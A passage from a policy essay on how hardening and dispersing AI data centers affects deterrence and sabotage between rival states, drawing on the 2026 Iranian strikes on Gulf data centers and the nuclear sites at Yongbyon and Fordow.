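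Amazon's customers in the Persian Gulf did better. In March, Iranian drones hit two of the company's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the sites. But it said most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or copies, so the attack was much too narrow to stop them. These were ordinary cloud services, though, which are easier to move than a training run that occupies tens of thousands of specialized chips.

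### Threatening something else the owner values

Abecassis expects a move from denial to punishment, which means threatening things other than the program. The worse a rival's odds of stopping the program, the more it has to rely on such threats.

The dispersal figures show roughly how much further harm the rival would have to threaten. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to the owner and the project costs 10. If the rival has a 90 percent chance of stopping a program at a single site, the owner can expect to gain only 10, which just covers the cost. With ten sites and a 35 percent chance, the expected gain is 65. To bring that back down to 10, the rival would need to threaten further harm worth at least 55, more than five times the cost of the project, and the owner would have to be sure the harm would follow.

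Hardening data centers does not protect the owner's ports, factories or satellites, so a rival can usually find something to threaten. Making the threat believable is harder, because the rival would have to carry it out after deterrence had failed, when destroying a port would no longer stop the program and would invite retaliation. Drawing on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence, Abecassis notes that strategists often consider credible denial more stable and less likely to escalate than punishment.

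Protection could also encourage broad threats by making a program harder to observe. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states can use the threat of sabotage to win inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a rival cannot threaten to respond to activity it cannot detect without inspections. The rival might therefore demand access by threatening assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI. Abecassis knows of no precedent for this and expects states to resist what amounts to blackmail. Even if they gave in, the rival would have reason to distrust whatever they chose to show.

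The move to punishment is not inevitable. Abecassis allows that governments, like people, often dislike risk, and that one facing a high chance of losing an enormous investment might hold back even if the gamble looked good on average. A modest threat of denial could then deter it, but dispersal lowers the chance of losing everything. Abecassis would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power, where rivals could more easily see a violation and stop it. This would delay the other benefits of AI.

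### What holds an attacker back

The strongest restraint on a broad attack is the victim's ability to reply with nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and that a public American commitment to retaliate would make China more cautious. Because AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, the victim may also see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended. This danger grows with the number of targets, since a government might believe that a single explosion at a data center was a limited warning but could hardly believe that of sixty missiles crossing its border.

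Mazarr's claim that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons also looks stronger given the arithmetic. If any one of 200 sites could keep a program going, three strikes on each site, each with a 90 percent chance of success, would have only an 82 percent chance of stopping the program. That is 600 strikes against a country that is shooting back. A rival would have to choose between nuclear war and leaving the program alone, and nearly any government would leave it alone. The claim is less reassuring for a program that depends on a few very large sites.

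Nuclear weapons seem better at preventing a war than at limiting one that has started. Russia's nuclear arsenal did not stop Ukraine from striking Yandex. Ukraine called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on its own data centers, and within days it also hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. By then, each side had already faced most of the political consequences of attacking the other.

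Harm to civilians is a weaker restraint. After the Yandex strikes, Meduza reported trouble with payments, an airport's online services, news sites and glucose monitors used by people with diabetes. One customer who kept all their money with Yandex could not buy food. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which were not in the war, could not order taxis. Iran and Ukraine both went ahead with attacks that caused such damage, though a government that cared about its reputation might hesitate.

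International law restrains attackers less than one might expect. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data center becomes a lawful target in wartime if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive compared with that advantage. The United States and Israel hold that a building in military use is a target as a whole, so an attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside as civilian harm, but the International Committee of the Red Cross would count it. Under either view, inconvenience to civilians does not count, but damage to their health from the loss of critical medical services does.

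These rules are hard to apply to an attack on a superintelligence project. The military advantage must be definite rather than speculative, and a rival that bombs a laboratory because of what its models might do in three years would have trouble showing that. The rival would have much less trouble if the army already ran its intelligence software in the same building. A peacetime strike would also raise the separate question of whether the attacker may use force at all.

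Protection affects these legal judgments too. The Just Security analysis points out that if military data is backed up at several sites, destroying one brings little advantage, so even moderate civilian harm might be excessive. An attacker could answer that it must hit all the sites together to gain anything. In the Red Cross's view, an attacker should also consider less harmful methods, such as a cyber operation, if they are feasible. If nobody can hack the network, the attacker no longer has that alternative, which removes one legal objection to bombing.

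An owner's early choices about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians once war comes, as Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) stress in *Data Centers at War*. Remote sites, which Delaney and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* both recommend, would expose fewer civilians. But the cheapest way to disperse a program is to rent space in commercial data centers that also serve banks and clinics. That makes attacking the program politically riskier, and leaves the banks and clinics to suffer if the rival attacks anyway. Under the law, states should instead keep military computing apart from civilian services where they can. South Korea did this with a dedicated defense data center, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data.

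### Fewer attacks, but worse ones

The need for a broader attack deters a rival if the added risks outweigh what it would gain by stopping the program. This is most likely in peacetime, between nuclear powers, when moving from hacking to missiles would be a major escalation and the sites share no weak point. A rival that only wants to avoid falling behind would probably accept the program, or keep hacking and hope for a few months' delay.

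All of this may fail to deter a rival that expects a foreign superintelligence to overwhelm it, which is the case that worries Hendrycks and Khoja. For such a rival, increasing the attacker's losses from 5 to 60 may change only its choice of attack. In that case, moderate protection is the worst level, because it stops cyberattacks but leaves missile strikes with a good chance of success.

Protection can also make attacks less likely but leave everyone worse off. Suppose an exposed program faces a 40 percent chance of a hack that does 5 units of harm, for an expected loss of 2. Strong computer security rules out the hack but leaves a 1 percent chance of a missile exchange that does 1,000 units of harm, for an expected loss of 10. Security would reduce the expected loss only if the chance of an exchange were below 0.2 percent. Nobody can estimate such a small probability with any confidence,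 and a government that had just gone a year without a successful hack would probably believe it was safer.

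## What can a rival infer about the discloser's intentions?

A rival that learns of a protected data center has to judge both how much harder the site has become to sabotage and what the protection suggests about the owner's intentions. The earlier timing example covered only the first judgment, because it held q, the chance that the project is dangerous, at 40 percent while the bunker was built. In practice, news of the bunker may raise q, and a higher q means that a smaller fall in the rival's chance of success is enough to prompt an attack.

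Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that hardens its project while refusing to negotiate confirms its hostile intentions. Most disclosures would be less clear-cut. They justify less suspicion the more often owners who have no wish to dominate anyone take the same precautions.

### Forts and what they protect

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, even if it wants nothing from them, a problem known as the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies.

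The dilemma nearly disappears if observers can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, because peaceful states can then recognize each other and get some warning when a state prepares to attack. Jervis's clearest example of a defensive measure is a fort, which cannot move and so cannot occupy anyone else's land.

A buried data center resembles a fort in that respect, but a model trained there can run anywhere and might design weapons or break into foreign networks. The concrete is purely defensive, but a rival cannot easily respond to it separately from the computers it protects, which may have offensive uses.

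Even real forts did not always reassure the neighbors. Jervis points out that Hitler built a line of them. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once fortifications kept France out of Germany, the countries of Central Europe would begin to rethink their foreign policies. Germany could not attack anyone with the forts, but they would remove the French threat that had helped to restrain it elsewhere. A rival under MAIM would object to a bunker for much the same reason. Air defenses can also make an attack possible. Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield.

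A rival's reading of an ambiguous measure also depends on how vulnerable the rival feels. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe behind the sea and could wait for a troublemaker to make its intentions clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger by the time those intentions were clear, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' affairs much earlier. A country with secure nuclear forces and a competitive AI industry can wait as Britain did. A country that is far behind in AI and doubts its nuclear deterrent is in a position closer to Austria's.

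### How far the news should change a rival's mind

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the owner of a data center seeks dominance. It expects 80 percent of owners who seek dominance to harden their sites, and 20 percent of other owners to do so. Of 100 owners, 32 of the 40 who seek dominance would harden their sites, as would 12 of the other 60. Since 32 of the 44 owners with hardened sites would seek dominance, seeing a hardened site should raise the rival's estimate from 40 percent to about 73 percent.

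If 60 percent of the other owners harden, 36 do so instead of 12. The estimate then rises only to 32 out of 68, or about 47 percent.

The estimate can replace q in the timing condition. If the rival loses 20 by attacking and 100 from a dangerous project, it attacks at once when waiting would lower its chance of success by more than 0.2 × (1 − q) / q. The table shows what happens if the new protection will lower that chance from 80 to 60 percent.

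| Other owners who harden | Rival's estimate after the disclosure | Fall in success needed to prompt an attack | Response to a fall of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 7.5 points | Attack now |
| 40% | 57% | 15 points | Attack now |
| 60% | 47% | 22.5 points | Wait, then attack if the project is dangerous |
| 80% | 40% | 30 points | Wait, then attack if the project is dangerous |

If the rival had kept its original estimate of 40 percent, a 20-point fall would not have been enough to make it attack. In the first two rows, it attacks because the hardening changed its beliefs about the owner. Its decision changes when about 53 percent of the other owners harden.

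A rival can also infer something about a state's intentions from a site left exposed. If only 20 percent of harmless owners harden, seeing an exposed site lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that its owner is harmful to about 14 percent. If 60 percent harden, the estimate falls only to 25 percent. A state therefore gains more trust by staying exposed when few harmless owners harden.

Nobody has reliable figures for any of this, so a rival has to guess how often harmless owners harden, based on the dangers it thinks they face. Jervis observes that states tend to underestimate how much they threaten others, and under MAIM the rival is one of those dangers, since it has threatened to sabotage AI projects. If it thinks a peaceful owner has no reason to fear it, it may guess that 20 percent of harmless owners harden when the true figure is 60 percent, and attack when it should have waited.

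The rival would lose little from this mistake by its own valuation. If the true estimate is 47 percent, it values attacking now at about 17.6 and waiting at about 18.8. It therefore has little incentive to check its assumptions before attacking, even though slightly more than half of the projects it attacked on this basis would be harmless.

### Ordinary reasons to protect a data center

Theft is probably the most common worry. According to Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), security is very lax even at the largest and best-established Western laboratories, so a company that fixes this is mostly doing what it should have done already. Criminals who use AI to break into networks make the work more urgent. These dangers explain strict access controls, staff vetting and networks cut off from the internet, and terrorism explains guards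 and blast walls, but none of them explains missile interceptors.

Dispersal often has nothing to do with attack. Epoch AI, for example, studied it as a possible way to deal with a shortage of electricity. A rival that sees a company spread its chips among several power plants therefore learns almost nothing about the company's aims, even though dispersal makes the program harder to stop.

Even an underground site can have an ordinary history. Data centers in the United States, China and Europe already occupy disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

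A rival can learn more from measures that have no ordinary explanation. Jervis finds that states pay special attention to acts they would not expect from a country content with its position. A new railway, for example, causes more alarm if it has no commercial value. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Germany was arming for defense. Chamberlain asked why Germany wanted more weapons when it was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully.

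The closest equivalent for AI might be a very deep bunker in the middle of a large country, far from any hostile neighbor, built even though it meant years of delay. Protection against thieves and terrorists would not require anything so elaborate. But the owner could answer that it was protecting itself from a great power that had threatened to bomb its data centers, a threat any leading state would face under MAIM.

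An owner seeking dominance can also claim an innocent reason for hardening. It might plan a bunker for years and announce it the week after a terrorist attack. So ordinary reasons for hardening reassure a rival, but they also help the owners it should worry about hide their intentions. In the third row of the table, where harmless hardening is common, 32 of the 68 hardened sites still belong to owners seeking dominance.

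### Attacks on data centers in the Gulf

The risk of war damage became a much stronger reason for hardening in March 2026, when Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. Analysts believe these were the first deliberate air attacks on data centers in a conflict (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

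It is less certain that the Bahrain strike was deliberate. Amazon said that the two Emirati sites were "directly struck" but that a drone had landed near the one in Bahrain, Fortune (2026) reported. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported its enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. A near miss is consistent with a deliberate attack, but Iran also had reason to present whatever its drones hit as a military target.

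Iran struck Bahrain again in July. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* also reports a cruise missile strike, but attributes the claim that it "destroyed" the site to Iranian state media. Amazon's later statements are consistent with a second attack. In March, it had reported damage to one facility in Bahrain. By September, it could not restart several facilities there and was still trying to restore two of its Emirati sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

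Iran has threatened other sites too. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of what they said was the location of Stargate UAE, the first part of a giant AI campus that the Emirates are building with American companies. The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site was indeed near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that on November 30 the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council threatened to attack American-linked data centers in the Middle East if the United States struck Iran again.

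The Emirates have responded with plans for hardening and dispersal. They had intended to put 5 gigawatts of AI capacity on a single ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. They now seem likely to spread most of it around the country, and are considering underground construction, missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling. They may put the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. This account comes from six people who spoke anonymously to Reuters, which could not establish how close the government was to a final plan. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

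Little about the redesign suggests a bid for superintelligence. Officials began the review soon after Iran's first strikes, and the measures are suited to defending against the missiles and drones Iran has used. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the Emirates are also considering moving parts of Dubai's new airport underground. Almost any government in that position would do something similar, so the news should hardly change a rival's estimate of what the owner wants.

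A network of protected sites would be harder for China to disable as well as for Iran, and it would run on advanced American chips that the Emirates obtained partly by agreeing to cut their AI ties with China. Even if a Chinese planner fully believed the Emirati explanation, China could still lose the option of disabling the network. If the planner's estimate stays at 40 percent, though, China would attack early only if its chance of success were about to fall by more than 30 percentage points.

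The strikes also affect how rivals should read bunkers elsewhere. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told reporters that such attacks would become more common and not be limited to the Middle East. Most data centers have fences, cameras and guards to stop intruders on the ground, but little to stop a drone from wrecking the cooling units outside. In 2025 a company that wanted air defenses for its servers would have looked eccentric or sinister. Now it can cite the strikes as a reason, though more convincingly in Abu Dhabi, which is within range of Iran's missiles, than in Iowa.

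### Whose decision was it?

The calculations so far assume that whoever decides to harden a site also decides what the country will do with AI. Delaney makes a similar simplification in his analysis of MAIM, but warns that it fits China better than the United States, where many private companies make key decisions about AI development. An American company might bury a data center to win a cautious customer. If Beijing mistakes this for government policy, it will draw unfounded conclusions about the White House's intentions.

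Suppose companies make three quarters of the decisions about hardening and harden half their sites whatever the government wants. The government makes the rest, and hardens 80 percent of the time if it seeks dominance and 20 percent if it does not. Seeing a hardened site should then raise a rival's estimate of the probability that the government seeks dominance from 40 percent to about 47 percent. A rival that attributes every decision to the government will instead estimate 73 percent, and attack when, according to the table, it should wait.

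Rivals have some reason to treat company and state as one. As Kahn reports, the Pentagon's cloud and command networks run on the same commercial infrastructure that serves banks and ride-hailing apps, and the American military uses Amazon's servers to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for turning the Gulf's data centers into targets by adding a military use to their commercial one. In the Emirates, company and state are even harder to separate, because the man who controls G42 is the president's brother and the national security adviser.

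China's system may encourage the same mistake. Arnold notes that leading Chinese AI companies have close ties to the government and must assist it on request. An official used to this system may doubt that a comparably important American company would build a fortified data center without consulting the US government.

A company's involvement does not make a project harmless either. Arnold points out that all the major American laboratories have said they aim to build AGI or superintelligence. A rival that fears loss of control over such a system has no reason to care whether a company or a ministry built it. Delaney expects the American government to become more involved if China begins sabotaging AI projects, so a bunker that a company built for commercial reasons might come under government direction during the crisis the rival fears.

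### A visible wall and a hidden project

Arnold's main objection to MAIM is that rivals cannot observe AI progress well enough to know when to intervene. They can track chips, computing power and data centers, but advances may depend just as much on new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. Senior American officials were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost much less to develop than leading American models.

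Overestimating or underestimating a rival could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is pulling ahead, and activates its sabotage plans, but China is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone responds.

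Disclosing a site's protection shows a rival more of the site but reveals little about its purpose. Satellites can photograph an excavation or a battery of interceptors, but they cannot show whether the chips underground are training a superintelligence or processing insurance claims. Dispersal gives intelligence services more places to watch, and computer security that keeps out thieves also keeps out spies who might have discovered the site's purpose. Arnold also expects states to spread false information to make their programs look less advanced than they are. A rival will therefore struggle to tell whether an owner that describes its site as harmless is telling the truth.

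This weakens the case for waiting. The timing example assumed that a rival who waits will certainly learn what the project is for. Under that assumption, waiting is worth 18.8 in the third row of the table, where the rival's estimate is 47 percent. If the rival waits and learns nothing, it must choose again when an attack has only a 60 percent chance of success, and attacking without knowing the project's purpose is then worth about 8.2. Since attacking now is worth 17.6, waiting is better only if the rival has at least an 89 percent chance of finding out.

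Few intelligence services could be that confident about a site designed to keep them out, though inspection might help. Without inspection, a rival may attack at once even if it believes the project is more likely harmless than dangerous.

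## How did rivals respond when North Korea and Iran were seen to have protected nuclear sites?

No government has yet had to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power's superintelligence project. The closest evidence comes from North Korea and Iran, which both built nuclear plants that their enemies feared and could not easily disable. North Korea showed its plant to American visitors in November 2010, and nobody attacked it. The United States, Britain and France exposed Iran's buried plant at Fordow in September 2009, and the United States bombed it nearly sixteen years later.

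Both plants enriched uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and bombs need about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce either, so outsiders cannot tell from the machines alone which one the owner plans to make.

### What North Korea showed in 2010

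On November 12, 2010, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited North Korea's Yongbyon complex with two Stanford colleagues. According to his report, *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), he expected a few small groups of centrifuges. From an observation deck he saw more than a thousand in two clean, modern halls, and the chief process engineer told him there were 2,000.

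Hecker estimated that the plant could make up to 2 tonnes of reactor fuel a year, or, if North Korea rearranged the centrifuges, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one or two bombs. His hosts insisted that they were making fuel. When he warned that the outside world would worry, an official replied that anyone could see the plant's purpose from the control room monitors, and that foreigners could think what they wanted.

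North Korea chose to reveal the plant, and showing it to Hecker, a famous weapons scientist, was a good way to make its enrichment claims credible. The engineer said that his staff had not wanted to show the plant but that their superiors had told them to. On each of Hecker's six earlier trips, officials had denied having any enrichment program. Then, in September 2009, North Korea told the UN Security Council that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. "No one believed us," an official reminded Hecker, according to his slides in *Return trip to North Korea* (Hecker, 2010).

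The building was barely protected. It stood above ground, under a bright blue roof, in a complex that satellites had watched for decades, and American aircraft could presumably have destroyed it in an afternoon. But Hecker had been inside it in February 2008, when it was a workshop for reactor fuel, and North Korea had since gutted and refitted it without outsiders noticing. His greatest concern was that a plant at least as large, set up to make bomb material, might exist somewhere else, though he did not claim that one probably did. A military planner who thought there was an even chance of a second plant would have had to conclude that bombing Yongbyon had at most a 50 percent chance of ending enrichment, however accurate the bombs.

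### How Washington and Seoul read it

In Seoul ten days after the tour, the American envoy for North Korea, Stephen Bosworth, called the news disappointing, provocative and a violation of a Security Council resolution (Bosworth, 2010, *Remarks Following Meeting with Foreign Minister Kim Sung-hwan*). But he also said "this is not a crisis" and that the news had not surprised the United States, which had followed North Korea's interest in enrichment for years.

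According to a transcript on Defence IQ, a State Department spokesman told reporters that North Korea often did something outrageous and then expected others to jump through hoops, and that the United States would not reward it for bad behavior. American officials treated the display mainly as a bargaining move. They set no deadline for action and did not say that force had become useless. Some of this calm may have been for the public, since a government without a good military option has reason to deny a crisis.

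South Korea was more alarmed. On the day of Bosworth's remarks, its defense minister, Kim Tae-young, told parliament that Seoul would discuss with Washington whether to bring back the American tactical nuclear weapons withdrawn from the South in 1991. His ministry soon played the idea down. The day after Kim spoke, North Korean artillery shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. The South fired back at the guns but did not attack Yongbyon.

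### Why nobody attacked Yongbyon

Hecker thought a military attack was "out of the question." By then North Korea had tested two nuclear devices, and he estimated that it had enough plutonium for four to eight simple bombs. Its artillery could also reach Seoul. An attacker would have risked nuclear or artillery retaliation to destroy a plant that might not have been the only one of its kind.

North Korea's artillery may have been enough by itself to deter an attack. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon, when North Korea had not yet tested a weapon and the complex was its only known source of bomb material. Fear of a war that would devastate Seoul weighed heavily against it, and a visit to Pyongyang by former President Jimmy Carter then opened the way to a negotiated freeze. The restraint of 2010 therefore had a precedent in which centrifuge plants played no part.

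Suppose the chance of an attack in 2010 would have been 2 percent if Yongbyon had been North Korea's only plant, and the possibility of a second plant cut it to 1 percent. The chance of no attack would then have risen only from 98 to 99 percent, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence that the possible second plant deterred anyone.

North Korea later became much harder to disarm. It went from no nuclear weapons in 2001 to perhaps 50 in 2021, according to Stanford University's description of Hecker's book *Hinge Points*. By 2017 its arsenal was menacing enough to deter the United States, but President Trump's advisers still debated a limited preventive attack known as a "bloody nose" strike, as the *Introduction for Hinge Points* recounts. Such a strike could hardly have ended the program, but its supporters hoped it would frighten North Korea into changing course. Rivals who know that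 bombing cannot stop a program do not always stop considering it, though in this case the United States did not attack.

North Korea has since displayed more of its enrichment program. In September 2024 state media published its first photographs of centrifuges, which showed Kim Jong Un walking between long rows of them, and in January 2025 it showed him at a nuclear material plant again. It did not say where either visit took place. Analysts suspected that one visit was to Kangson, near Pyongyang. In June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported a new building at Yongbyon that resembled the one at Kangson. Hecker's worry about other sites now looks well founded. South Korea condemned the 2024 display, and neither display led to an attack.

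Hecker's tour had shown rivals where to find centrifuges, whereas the photographs proved that the centrifuges existed without revealing their location. A state with AI chips in a hidden bunker could release similar photographs. Pictures of server racks would be less alarming than pictures of centrifuges, though, because every large technology company has server racks.

### How Fordow came to light

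Iran told the IAEA in a letter on September 21, 2009, that it was building a second enrichment plant. The plant, called Fordow, lay inside a mountain near Qom and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Four days after the letter, President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France announced that their intelligence agencies had been following the project for years. Western officials believed Iran had sent the letter because it had found out that they knew about the plant.

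Obama said the plant's "size and configuration" were inconsistent with a peaceful program. Three thousand centrifuges were too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for about one bomb a year. According to an IAEA summary that November, Iran said that Israel and others had threatened to attack its main enrichment plant at Natanz, and that it wanted a reserve plant so enrichment would continue if they did.

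Iran's explanation was plausible because the threats were real, but a reserve plant for a peaceful program would look much like one for a secret weapons program. Keeping the plant secret hurt Iran's case at least as much as building it inside a mountain. The IAEA held that Iran should have declared the plant when it decided to build it, while Iran claimed that an older rule let it wait until six months before nuclear material arrived.

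Iran's best-informed rivals knew about the site years before the public announcement on September 25, 2009, and had time to plan, so what happened in the days afterward is a poor measure of how they reacted to the discovery.

### Barak's zone of immunity

Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister, argued that protection shortened the time to act. In late 2011, The Jerusalem Post's *Barak Intl community starts to accept zone of immunity* explained his "zone of immunity" as the point at which Iran would have moved everything it needed for a weapon too far underground for Israeli bombs to reach. In another statement, quoted by the blog Emptywheel, Barak said the real dividing line might come before any Iranian decision to build a bomb, at the point when "dispersal, protection and survivability" made a strike impractical.

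This is almost exactly the closing-window argument from the timing example. The date of the protection would determine when Israel had to act, whether or not it knew by then what Iran had decided. PBS (2012) noted that American officials saw no active weapons program that year. The Council on Foreign Relations objected that an attack on Barak's terms would hit a latent capability that might eventually lead to a weapon. Barak answered that by the time Iran built a weapon, nobody could do anything "surgically" to block it. He expected an Iran immune to attack to get the bomb, as North Korea and Pakistan had, rather than be stopped like Iraq and Syria, whose reactors Israel had destroyed.

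In February 2012, Barak said that Iran was about to enter the zone of immunity, according to Jewish Journal's *Israel* (2012). By November, he expected the critical point in "next spring or early summer," as The Jewish Press (2012) reported. He said the delay came from Iran turning part of its more highly enriched uranium into research reactor fuel, which was harder to use for a bomb. Israel's timetable had changed because of how Iran used its uranium, although the mountain site was no easier to hit.

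Israel came close to attacking Iran anyway. In 2015 Israeli television broadcast recordings in which Barak described three abandoned plans to strike Iran between 2010 and 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015). He said that the head of the armed forces reported in 2010 that they were not ready, two ministers balked in 2011, and the last plan clashed with a joint exercise with American troops. He did not say that any of the plans failed because Fordow had become too strong. But Barak was defending his own record, and some Israelis have always suspected that the threats were partly meant to frighten other countries into tougher sanctions.

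The United States did not accept his deadline. At a Pentagon press conference with Barak on November 29, 2012, U.S. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said that sanctions left "time and space" for diplomacy (U.S. Department of Defense, *Joint Press Conference with Secretary Panetta and Minister Barak*, 2012). Barak doubted that sanctions would bring Iran's leaders to a moment of truth and wanted that moment to come before Iran reached the zone, according to *Israel’s retiring defense chief thinks Iran needs to be* (2012).

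The United States and Israel disagreed about how soon to act partly because they had different weapons. The United States was developing the GBU-57, a bomb of about 13 tonnes for deeply buried targets, and Israel had neither the bomb nor an aircraft able to carry it. Fordow, built inside a mountain, could therefore be out of Israel's reach but still within America's. The United States had reason to think it could wait, but Israel had reason to hurry, because waiting would mean trusting a future American president to act on its behalf.

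Israel held off on attacking, and diplomacy followed. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow and accepted close inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment there the next year. Neither Israel nor the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in this period, but covert sabotage continued, with a series of explosions and power failures at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel.

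### The strikes of 2025 and what they achieved

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, more than a decade after the window for a strike was supposed to have closed. The United States joined nine days later and dropped 14 GBU-57s on Fordow and Natanz, according to *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026).

Other changes had made an attack easier. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defenses in 2024 and had crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets had helped to deter it. Iran had also enriched uranium to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. And the United States had improved its weapons to hit Fordow. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after the raid that two officers at a Pentagon agency had studied the site for about fifteen years and had concluded early on that no existing bomb could destroy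 it. Barak had treated Iran's immunity from attack as permanent once reached, but the attackers regained the ability to strike.

On June 12, 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant to the IAEA, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of the planned visit. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later said that he had ordered the preparations in November 2024, so the declaration cannot have caused them, even though the dates suggest that it provoked the attack.

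The campaign was much wider than a raid on one bunker. Israel also killed nuclear scientists and military commanders and bombed missile sites. This only loosely fits the prediction that protection leads to broader attacks, because Israel saw Iran's missiles as a separate threat and would probably have bombed them even if Fordow had been unprotected.

How far the strikes set Iran back is still uncertain. Trump said they had "obliterated" the nuclear sites. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, leaked within days, put the delay at a few months, and a Pentagon spokesman later put it at one to two years. According to Reuters, the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except the one at Isfahan.

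Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to establish how much of it survived or where it is. A year after the strikes, the agency had no information on the stockpile, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

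In an account published by Tablet, Barak later defined the zone of immunity as the point at which a strike would cause too little damage and delay to be worthwhile. By that definition, nobody can yet say whether Fordow was in the zone in 2025. It was not if Iran lost two years and much of its uranium, but it may have been if Iran lost only a few months and its rivals lost track of the uranium, even though the bombs hit their target.

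### Iran digs deeper

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel again went to war with Iran and bombed its nuclear facilities. An interim deal in June was supposed to let inspectors back in, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). In mid-November, Iran was still keeping them out of the bombed sites, and the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was. Large-scale fighting had mostly stopped by then, but there was no settlement.

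Iran has meanwhile concentrated on Pickaxe Mountain, a deeper site near Natanz. Satellite images in July showed activity there but little movement at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, according to Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026). Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more building at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than at any earlier time. Estimates of the site's depth range from at least 80 meters to about 100, and analysts doubt that even the GBU-57 could destroy it.

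Neither the United States nor Israel hit Pickaxe Mountain in either war, according to Ynet's *'Deeper, larger and more fortified'* (2026). Its depth may have deterred them, or there may have been nothing inside worth bombing, since Iran says no nuclear work takes place there. Either way, the site's depth has not permanently ruled out an attack. In September, the United States was exploring ways to strike underground facilities, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Pickaxe Mountain sees construction surge as US weighs underground strikes*. In late November, Trump said any new American attack would "definitely" include Pickaxe Mountain, but added that the United States had seen no real activity there lately.

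Trump's threat is mixed evidence for the closing-window reading. He said the site would be on the target list if an attack came for any reason, not that the digging would cause an attack. Construction may therefore add a target to the next war without causing the war.

It is also unclear what Iran will put in the tunnels at a newer site near Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan, where visible work began in December 2025. Cook reports that one group of analysts could not rule out a nuclear purpose, while another researcher thought the site might be a missile base.

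### Display, exposure and other causes

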